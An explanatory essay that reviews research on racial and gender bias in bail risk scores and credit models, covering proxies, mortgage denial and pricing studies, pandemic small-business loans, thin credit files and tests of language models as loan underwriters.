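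The reversal in this example depends on the judge acting on information the developer could not see, and on the court recording missed dates accurately. If the score predicted arrest instead, label bias could raise Black defendants' scores while selection lowered them. Past prejudice is therefore a good reason to suspect that a score is biased, but it does not show which group the score favours.

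Lenders sometimes use the records of similar people who got loans to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. It fails when the refused applicants differed from these borrowers in ways their files do not show. Lenders may also know little about the people they accept. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that thin credit files make scores less reliable for historically underserved groups.

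### Proxies

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that American law's commitment to colour-blindness leads most developers to leave race out of their models. But they may still keep proxies for it. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that found the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors of how long employees would stay in a job. Because American neighbourhoods are segregated, that distance can also be a proxy for race, and Evolv decided not to use it, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with race to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

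Some proxies for race are easy to give up. Once Ruth's bank looked at payment histories, it could drop neighbourhood without losing accuracy. Payment history was also correlated with race in that example, but it was the bank's best predictor of repayment.

An arrest record is harder to classify because it reflects both a person's past conduct and past policing. Two people who have each committed two offences may have different records if one belongs to the heavily policed group and the other to the lightly policed group. With arrest rates of 60% and 40% per offence, and assuming that one arrest does not affect the next, the first person has an 84% chance of at least one arrest on record and the second has a 64% chance. Removing arrest records would narrow this gap but also discard real information about conduct. Mayson argues that such a trade-off is unavoidable wherever the predicted outcome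 is correlated with race, because the facts that predict it will be correlated with race too.

Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a proxy made up of several of them. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of one group and 40% of another. Any one of them is weak evidence of group membership, raising even odds to 1.5 to 1. But if the facts are otherwise unrelated, the odds that a person belongs to the first group are about 11 to 1 when eight are true and about 58 to 1 when all ten are. Some credit models use thousands of variables. *Input Fallacy* (2022) argues that it is a mistake to judge a lender's algorithm by its inputs. Cofone, a law professor, also argues that blocking protected traits does little to prevent discrimination.

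### Measuring the bias in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, measured how much racial disparity enters a bail score through its inputs, after accounting for the missing outcomes of people in jail. They asked whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants who would have the same misconduct outcome if released. Misconduct means missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ends. This comparison is close to the one behind equalized odds.

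Arnold and colleagues' data cover 567,687 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Of those released, 27% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants then committed misconduct. The researchers first built a conventional score from the released defendants, using 12 inputs that covered sex, age, the current charge, past convictions and past misconduct, but not race.

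Nobody could observe how the defendants in jail would have behaved if released. New York assigns bail judges by a rotating calendar, so the assignment is close to random among defendants who appear in the same courtroom and shift, on the same day of the week and in the same month. The 265 judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them, some more than 85%. Suppose that judges who release 60%, 75% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 27%, 30% and 33% among the people they release (invented figures). Extending this linear trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 35%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those in jail.

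This does not reveal what any particular jailed person would have done, but a linear score doesn't require that information because it depends only on averages and correlations. Arnold and colleagues used the same method to estimate how misconduct is related to race and to each input among all defendants.

They could then trace the disparity to its sources. For each input, they compared Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct and calculated the remaining difference, Γ. They multiplied this by the weight of the input in the score, β, and added up the results:

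gap in scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ₁₂β₁₂

For example, if a past felony conviction were 8 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction added 10 points to predicted risk, that input would contribute 0.8 points to the gap. (These figures are invented too.)

All 12 inputs differed by race in this comparison, and nearly all of them raised the scores of Black defendants. The total gap was 2.5 percentage points, or about 8%. It was 2.4 points for a score that predicted only rearrest and 1.1 points for one that predicted only missed court dates. If a court used the conventional score to jail as many people as New York's judges did, it would release about 5% fewer Black defendants than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An earlier study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also found discrimination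 in two bail algorithms that did not use race.

To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues subtracted each input's Γ from its values for Black defendants and refitted the score. The gap fell to zero by construction, and the predictions' mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional score's. They describe removing the gap while improving accuracy as a rare "free lunch".

The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which reduced the error by about 12.5% and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then made the score very slightly less accurate. A court that moved from the conventional score to the final one would get a more accurate score and close the gap, but a court that had already corrected for missing outcomes would lose a little accuracy by closing it.

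The estimates depend on extending a trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. When Arnold and colleagues extended the trend in other ways, the gap in the conventional score ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7 points, but the estimate after correcting for missing outcomes ranged from 2.1 to 4.2 points.

The study's measure of misconduct still includes rearrest, which is a deeper limitation. If New York police were more likely to arrest Black people who reoffended than others who reoffended, the study would count that extra risk of arrest as a real difference between defendants. The corrected score also has to adjust its inputs using each defendant's race, which raises legal problems, and it will generally fail other fairness criteria.

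### When leaving a trait out does harm

Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, gives an example of how ignoring race can hurt Black defendants. Police there arrested Black men so often, for such trivial things, that three past arrests were little evidence of a Black man's risk. For a white man, three arrests were unusual and suggested a real risk. A score that ignores race has to give both men the same points for those arrests, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

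There is some evidence of this beyond New Orleans. Mayson reports that tool developers found past misdemeanour convictions less predictive of a serious new arrest for people of colour than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission stopped using past arrests in its model because their meaning differed so much by race, although this made the model less accurate. Weighting arrests differently by race could have kept the information and lowered Black defendants' average score.

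The evidence is more direct for sex. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, used records of 14,310 offenders to test a federal risk tool that leaves sex out. The tool predicted arrest well for both men and women, but its scores overstated women's chance of arrest. Courts or probation officers who relied on it could treat women too harshly.

In lending, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Anti-discrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They used public data from an international lender to simulate different legal rules for non-mortgage loans. Rules that banned the use of gender, as American law does, substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. When women repay better than men with the same recorded facts, a score that cannot use gender overestimates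 the women's risk because it groups them with the men.

Adding race to a score can help Black defendants when the inputs are distorted but the outcome is measured accurately, as in Mayson's example. It can do harm when the outcome itself is distorted. In the example of the two policed groups, the score that ignored group membership was right about offending, so adding group membership would have done harm.

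Court data may have both problems at once, and they can cancel out. Suppose 60% of offences lead to arrest in one group and 40% in another that is more lightly policed. Three past arrests then correspond to about five offences for a person in the first group and about seven and a half for a person in the second. If each keeps offending at the same pace as before, each can expect three more arrests. A score based on past arrests would predict future arrests equally well for both groups, and adding race would change nothing, even though the person from the lightly policed group commits 50% more offences.

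## Do automated lenders discriminate less than loan officers?

Automated lenders probably discriminate less than loan officers when they decide who gets a loan, although the evidence from mortgages is mixed. They do not clearly discriminate less when they set the price. Automating approvals can prevent a prejudiced loan officer from turning away profitable customers. But a lender can use software to charge more to people who are unlikely to look for a better offer, and those people may more often be Black or Hispanic.

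Most American mortgage lenders run applications through automated systems but leave the final decision to a human underwriter. Fintech (financial technology) lenders take applications online, without face-to-face contact, and automate more of the process.

### The missing credit scores

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most American lenders to report their mortgage applications to the government, which publishes much of the data. Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, analysed about 2.4 million applications from 2019 for The Markup, an investigative news organisation. All were from people seeking a conventional mortgage, which the government does not insure, to buy a home to live in. The analysis used a logistic regression to predict denial from race and 16 other variables, including income, the size of the loan relative to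 the property's value, and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income).

The odds of being denied were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants who matched them on the other variables. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. If lenders denied 10% of white applicants, a ratio of 1.8 would mean that they denied about 17% of similar Black applicants. In most categories of debt, lenders also approved a larger share of white applicants earning less than $100,000 than of Black applicants earning at least that much.

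The industry's main objection was that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* also criticized the analysis for ignoring government-insured loans, which are designed for people with lower scores and small down payments.

The first objection is serious. Martinez could not include credit scores because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withholds them to protect applicants' privacy. The median score of Black applicants was 694, nearly 60 points below that of white applicants, so leaving scores out almost certainly exaggerated the racial gap. Martinez replied that the bureau had found higher denial rates for people of colour even among applicants with the same score. That finding suggests that scores do not explain the whole gap, but it does not show how much they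 explain.

The second objection is weaker. Black applicants got conventional loans 61% of the time and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration almost 65% of the time, while white applicants got each kind about 75% of the time.

The argument resumed in 2025, when the Financial Times analysed mortgage data for 2018 to 2023. It found lenders were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white ones, according to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times Study Finding Blacks Twice as Likely as Whites to Have* (2025).

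### Automated recommendations and human decisions

Federal Reserve researchers Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for conventional and government-backed loans, and could also see what an automated underwriting system had recommended in each case.

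Most American mortgages go through one of three such systems, which come from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The systems estimate the risk of default from facts such as late payments, savings and debts, and check whether the loan meets the rules of the relevant programme. They are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. A lender can reject an application that the system recommends, or approve one that it does not.

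| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 703 | 738 |
| System did not recommend approval | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender denied the loan | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Lender and system disagreed | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

Lenders denied every group more often than the systems did, and they disagreed with the systems most often about Black applicants. To see whether prejudice could explain this, Bhutta and colleagues compared the denial rates of increasingly similar applicants. The table gives the gap between each group and white applicants, in percentage points:

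| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, income, loan, lender and county | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The recorded facts explain more than three-quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants. Munnell and colleagues' study of Boston in 1990 found a gap of about 8 percentage points after similar adjustments. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since then to better compliance with fair lending law. As for the remaining gap, lenders were more likely to overrule favourable recommendations for minority applicants and unfavourable ones for white applicants.

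Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the last 2 points overstate unequal treatment, because the data leave out some of what lenders know, such as an applicant's savings. The automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data. The systems could not use race, so they must have been responding to something else about those applicants.

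They also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with similar finances. The unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the most lenient third. Strict lenders would produce this pattern if they applied tough standards to everyone and Black applicants met them less often. Among lenders with later results available, the stricter ones also had fewer late payers.

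This explanation is less convincing for Asian and Hispanic applicants. The systems treated them almost exactly like white applicants with the same recorded finances, yet lenders denied them more often. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Even if those reasons are accurate, they may reflect unequal treatment, since staff can help some applicants finish their paperwork but not others. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than comparable white borrowers to report that they had to redo paperwork because of delays.

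Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap in denials for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at fintech lenders than elsewhere. For Hispanic and Asian applicants there was no clear difference. If prejudiced staff caused the unexplained denials, fintech lenders should have fewer of them. The larger gap does not prove that fintech lenders discriminate, but it is evidence that taking applications online is not enough to make approvals fair. Bhutta and colleagues kept their estimate of 1 to 2 points of unexplained denials when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

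### Black-owned firms in the pandemic

The best evidence for automation comes from emergency loans to small businesses. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, which began in 2020, the US government fully guaranteed every loan and set its size as a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll. Private lenders handled the applications for a fee. They had no credit risk to assess and no price to set, but some received hundreds of times their normal number of applications and had to choose whom to serve first.

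In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used business owners' names and locations to estimate their race for 4.2 million of these loans. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms. These firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks, and 3.3% of loans from small banks, which had automated least.

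Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to use a fintech lender, but much of this gap has nothing to do with prejudice. Automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans and do not depend on branches, so they reach small firms in places with few banks. When Howell and colleagues compared firms of the same kind, in the same area, with loans of similar size, the gap fell to 12 points.

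Two further tests come closer to isolating the effect of automation. In the first, Howell and colleagues followed some smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software company during the programme. Before the change, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size and type of firm.

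The second test used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a bank or a fintech lender more or less at random. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan at fintech lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at banks, or about 12% in relative terms. A Black-owned firm whose application went to a bank was also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

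Because the firms did not choose where their applications went, it is hard to explain these results by differences in where Black owners prefer to borrow. Howell and colleagues also found that automation made more difference in places with more racial hostility, which they measured with internet searches and tests of bias, among other things. (One of them works for Ocrolus, which sells document-processing services to lenders and supplied some of the data.)

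But the lenders automated only paperwork, such as checking payrolls, and didn't need to predict who would repay. The study is strong evidence that lenders treat Black applicants more equally when staff have less say over whose application moves forward. It provides no evidence about credit scores, which the programme didn't use.

### The price of a mortgage

A lender that approves loans fairly can still charge some borrowers unfairly high interest rates. These are hard to detect because lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, and a researcher may not see everything the lender knew about the risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying mortgages for which someone other than the lender had taken on the risk.

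Their method relies on guarantees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A lender that sells a mortgage to one of them pays a fee, and in return does not bear the loss if the borrower defaults. The fee comes from a published grid and depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. An interest rate therefore has three parts:

interest rate = market rate + cost of the guarantee + lender's discretionary margin

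Suppose two people borrow in the same month and fall into the same cell of the grid. Suppose also that the market rate is 4% and the guarantee costs 0.2%, but one borrower pays 4.5% and the other pays 4.6%. The lender bears no credit risk on either loan, so the difference of 0.1 percentage points must come from its margin.

Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, both on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages and on FHA-insured ones. The gaps were largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, and cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. Fintech lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on FHA mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

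People often quote a more favourable result from the 2019 draft, in which Bartlett and colleagues put the cost at $765 million a year and reported that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan, and 3.6 basis points more on refinancing loans. At fintech lenders, the gaps were 5.3 and 2.0 basis points.

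Even in 2019, these numbers could be read in more than one way. Two months before the draft, Bartlett and colleagues presented the same fintech figures in slides and commented that such lenders discriminated "almost as much as traditional lenders". For a broader group that included other lenders with algorithmic systems, the slides gave a gap of 6.8 basis points on purchase loans, only 14% below the overall figure. The published finding of similar gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans should replace the 40% figure.

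The size of the gap is also uncertain. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, known as points, for a lower rate. If white borrowers do this more often, they will have lower rates without getting a better deal. Bartlett and colleagues tested this on loans for almost exactly 80% of the home's value, where the borrower had probably put all available cash into the down payment and had none left for points. The gap there was 9.4 basis points, so points do not seem to explain it. When they compared borrowers who used the same lender in the same county, the gap on purchase loans fell to about 5 basis points.

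Bhutta and colleagues found much smaller differences in the confidential data for 2018 and 2019. Black borrowers paid about 1 basis point more than comparable white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers about 2. Upfront fees on a $200,000 loan were $40 higher for Black borrowers and $80 higher for Hispanic borrowers. The price gap may have shrunk, or the earlier estimates may have included some differences unrelated to race.

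### The Apple Card

The best-known accusation against an automated lender came in 2019, a few months after the Apple Card launched, when the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on social media that the card's algorithm was biased against women. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he had received ten times his wife's credit limit although they had no separate accounts or assets (PaymentsJournal, *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*).

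New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card. Officials read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants and other witnesses, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. They examined whether the bank had intentionally judged people by their sex and whether its decisions had produced unequal outcomes, and found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" had comparable outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*.

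A couple can share all their money and still have very different credit records. If the mortgage and the older cards are in the husband's name, the wife may have a short credit history, even if she uses the same cards every day. A bank that scores each person separately may offer her much less credit.

The investigation was good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same records, which two customers' complaints could not have established either way. But it did not test whether the same record means the same risk for women and men. If women repay better than men with identical records, as Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues found for another lender's customers, equal credit limits would still undervalue the women. The department itself warned that the data behind a credit model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes" (quoted in Warwick, *Apple Card investigation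 finds no evidence of gender bias*).

The department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Banking Dive reports that approved customers had to wait six months to appeal against their credit terms, until the companies changed the policy during the investigation. A customer with an unexpectedly low limit had little way of knowing whether the cause was their sex, a limited credit history or a mistake.

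### Lending without officer discretion

If mortgage lenders had followed the automated recommendations in 2018 and 2019, they would have denied fewer people in every group. The gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants would have narrowed from 9.1 percentage points to 8.5, but it would have grown in relative terms, because the systems turned down Black applicants almost three times as often as white ones. Lower credit scores, smaller down payments and heavier debts account for most of the difference. Bhutta and colleagues point out that some of these disadvantages may come from discrimination elsewhere, for example when an applicant falls behind on debts after an employer treats them unfairly.

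People also produce some of the data that automated systems use. Naked Capitalism describes how a Black history professor at Johns Hopkins University and his wife applied to refinance their home. An appraiser valued it at $472,000, and the lender turned them down. Months later they applied for another loan, removed their family photographs and had a white colleague stand in for them. A second appraiser valued the house at $750,000. One pair of valuations does not prove prejudice, but a low valuation makes any loan look riskier. A formula that never used race would still have accepted $472,000 as the home's value.

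Automated lenders can also charge more to borrowers who are less likely to shop around. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders raise prices where they have few competitors or where borrowers tend to accept the first offer. If minority borrowers more often live in such places or compare fewer offers, they will pay more even if the lender never considers race. The smaller gap on refinancing fits this explanation, since people who already own a home have more experience and are usually in less of a hurry. Bartlett and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and a loan officer could use the same strategy. But online lending may also make it easier for borrowers to compare offers. The price gaps shrank between 2008 and 2015 as online lending spread, although they could not show that it caused the decline.

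## Do more accurate credit models widen or narrow the gaps?

The effect depends on where the extra accuracy comes from. When lenders apply a more flexible model to the same credit files, Black and Hispanic borrowers tend to gain less than white borrowers, and gaps in interest rates probably widen. Better information about people with sparse credit files can narrow the gap in approvals considerably, at least for minority applicants.

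### A better model of the same files

Better predictions usually leave some borrowers worse off. If the old and new models are both right on average, the average predicted risk stays the same, so if some borrowers' estimates fall, others' must rise. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage records to study who would gain and lose if lenders switched from logistic regression to machine learning. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, without giving either model the borrower's race.

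The random forest predicted default more accurately, but it lowered the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white borrowers. In a simple model of a mortgage market with competing lenders, more people could get a loan when lenders used machine learning, but interest rates differed more both between and within racial groups.

One possible reason is what Fuster and colleagues call flexibility, the new model's ability to follow the real relationship between the recorded facts and default more closely. An invented example shows how this can affect groups differently. Suppose the risk of default depends only on a person's debt. The old model can only fit a straight line to the three default rates below, while the new one can match each of them.

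| Debt | Actual default rate | Old prediction | New prediction | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% | 2% | 900 | 100 |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 4% | 900 | 100 |
| High | 12% | 11% | 12% | 700 | 300 |

Only people with medium debt get a lower risk estimate from the new model, and they make up 36% of group A but 20% of group B. Average predicted risk falls slightly in group A and rises by 0.4 percentage points in group B, even though the two groups default at the same rate at every level of debt and the new model has not inferred anyone's group.

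The other possible reason is triangulation, which means inferring race from a combination of permitted facts. If groups default at different rates for reasons missing from the credit file, a model that can infer race may raise the estimated default risk for every member of the group that defaults more often.

To separate the effects of triangulation and flexibility, Fuster and colleagues tested how much would change if they added race to the traditional model. If triangulation were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of the effect of machine learning. It did not, and they attribute the wider gaps mainly to flexibility. Stricter checks for proxies would therefore do little to prevent them. The wider gaps are not necessarily unfair, since in the invented example the old model undercharged people with high debt and overcharged people with medium debt.

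This study simulates the market, and its models were trained only on data from people who had received mortgages. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports a similar pattern among real lenders, where automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans and slightly larger gaps in cost. This is a correlation, and lenders that automate may differ from others in ways that also affect these gaps.

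Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models that used no sensitive traits on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, meaning the group's approval rate was 67% of the rate for other applicants. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the marginalised group with logistic regression and 35% with the neural network.

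The neural network had widened the gap, but Alcarva could reverse most of the increase with little loss of accuracy. Giving some past cases more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) summarises a study by Bono and colleagues, who found in a large UK credit dataset that machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making outcomes less fair for protected groups. Atif and Giudici also tested four kinds of model on American mortgage applications. They measured how far each prediction was from the actual result, then shuffled the group labels many times to see whether chance could explain the difference in errors between groups. Chance could not explain the difference for any of the four models. By this measure, models built from decision trees combined accuracy and fairness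 better than logistic regression did. But public mortgage data record whether lenders approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid, so the test provides little evidence about who would default.

### Thin files

No credit model can recover information that was never recorded. Lenders say that people who have had few loans, or have borrowed for only a few years, have thin files. Blattner and Nelson measured the consequences of thin files by linking credit reports for 50 million Americans to mortgage data and estimating each person's race from their name and address. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a competitor to the FICO score.

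Blattner and Nelson also needed to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. Most had other debts, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a car loan, a credit card or a home-equity loan within two years. The AUC of the credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

A single credit model might be less accurate for minority applicants because it fits the majority best, or because the same credit file indicates a different risk depending on the applicant's group. Lenders could fix either problem by changing the model. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods with up to 219 facts from each credit report. They trained a separate model for each group, and then a shared model that gave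 each group equal weight. Neither change did much to reduce the difference in accuracy.

The files themselves explained more:

| Credit file | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 accounts | 0.72 |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 |
| Serious default in the past | 0.72 |
| No default in the past | 0.82 |

Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on record. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types and found that differences in the mix of types between the two groups explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap.

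The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default. A first default is apparently harder to predict for applicants who are poor or belong to a minority. Adding records from payday lenders, which often do not report to the main credit bureaus, made no difference. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these applicants may have less stable incomes, but their evidence for this is limited.

### How a noisy score leads to refusals

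A noisy score can hurt reliable borrowers even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, a sensible lender gives less weight to a less precise score and relies more on the average for applicants of that kind. With only one source of information, the lender's estimate is

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose the average applicant rates 50 on some scale, the lender requires an estimate of at least 60, and an applicant scores 70. If w is 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan.

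Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. This extra noise would reduce w in the example from 0.8 to about 0.45. The estimate for the same score would then be 59, and the lender would refuse the loan. American lenders may not use an applicant's race to make this adjustment, but they can see that a file contains only one or two accounts.

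Lenders in the study approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. In a simulation where credit scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of the gain came from approving reliable borrowers whom lenders had been refusing by mistake.

Low-income applicants gained much less. Their approval rate also started at about 35%, compared with more than 50% for people with higher incomes, but equal precision raised it by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified more applicants who were bad risks. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision can halve approval disparities for disadvantaged groups. This fits the results for minority applicants but not those for low-income applicants.

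Blattner and Nelson also looked for signs of prejudice. Banks lend more shortly before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, and the extra loans show how risky borderline applicants are. If banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who only just got a loan should default less often than other borderline borrowers. The default rates were similar, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for the rest, so the gap in approvals could be large even without a double standard.

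A lender could force its model to approve more people with thin files, but this would not show which of them were likely to repay. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better credit reports would help more than better formulas. But people build a credit record mostly by borrowing, so an applicant who is refused today may still have a thin file in five years and may be refused again for the same reason.

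Some refused applicants would also have to change more than others to be approved. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure this as the smallest set of changes that would get an applicant approved, with harder changes counting for more. For example, one person might need $200 more income and another $400. In their mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Those criteria compare decisions on a single day, so they miss this difference.

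### Rent, bank accounts and college degrees

Information from outside the credit report, which lenders call alternative data, could break this cycle. It includes rent payments, bank account transactions, and education. Blattner and Nelson's simulation gives some reason for optimism. When they removed everything lenders knew apart from the credit score, wrongful refusals became more unequal, so the other information was already helping minority and low-income applicants.

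Many people who have never had a mortgage have paid rent on time for years. Fannie Mae began counting rent payments in its automated system in 2021, and only in the applicant's favour. It looked at a sample of applicants who had not recently owned a home and whom the system had not recommended, and said that 17% of them could have received a recommendation if the system had considered their rent. Bank account records are also promising. In 2019 FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, examined data from six lenders and found that these records predicted repayment about as well as traditional scores.

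Wider access may also bring more defaults. *Screening with Price and Data* fits a theoretical model to the results of a fintech lender that uses alternative data. In the model, better data can raise the default rate because the lender finds it profitable to serve a riskier set of applicants. A rise in defaults therefore does not prove that the new data predict badly.

Education is the most disputed kind of alternative data, largely because of Upstart, an American online lender that considers where applicants studied and what jobs they have. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published Upstart's comparison of its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower.

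The next year the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the test but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its lending.

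The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, and identified an alternative model with a smaller gap. When the monitoring ended in 2024, the monitor and Upstart still disagreed about whether the alternative was accurate enough to realistically replace Upstart's model.

The company's figures do not refute the advocates' complaint, because a model could approve more people of every race than a traditional score does and still charge Howard graduates more because of where they studied. But a handful of hypothetical borrowers cannot show how Upstart treats Black applicants in general. The monitor's analysis of real applications is better evidence on that point, though a gap in approvals does not show how much education contributed to it.

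### Language models as underwriters

Large language models add another possible source of bias, because they are trained on huge amounts of text rather than on loan records. A bank might use one to extract facts from documents for another model, or to talk to customers. Few researchers expect a bank to let a general-purpose chatbot approve mortgages by itself, and specialised models usually predict default better from tables of financial data.

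Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran an early test. They took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Their main model was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced. It recommended approval less often and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants who were identical in every other respect:

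| Gap between Black and white applicants | Average credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 8.5 percentage points | 13.3 percentage points |
| Interest rate | 35 basis points | 47 basis points |

A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns. Most lenders would not tell a model the applicant's race, but gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was a name or a city.

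Risk does not seem to explain the gaps. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. After adjustment for credit risk, GPT-4 Turbo suggested similar interest rates for both groups when the prompt left out race, but it suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers when race was included.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the average gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates, from 35 to 14 basis points. A lender that checked only approvals could have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

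The more recent *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested language models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The models approved both groups at the same rate and with similar confidence. Tripathy and Buckmann mainly used Google's Gemma 3 and repeated the core tests on models from Meta and Alibaba. These models may be fairer than the earlier ones, but the two experiments also used different prompts and applications. Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask for interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues' gap had been harder to remove. Their models are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

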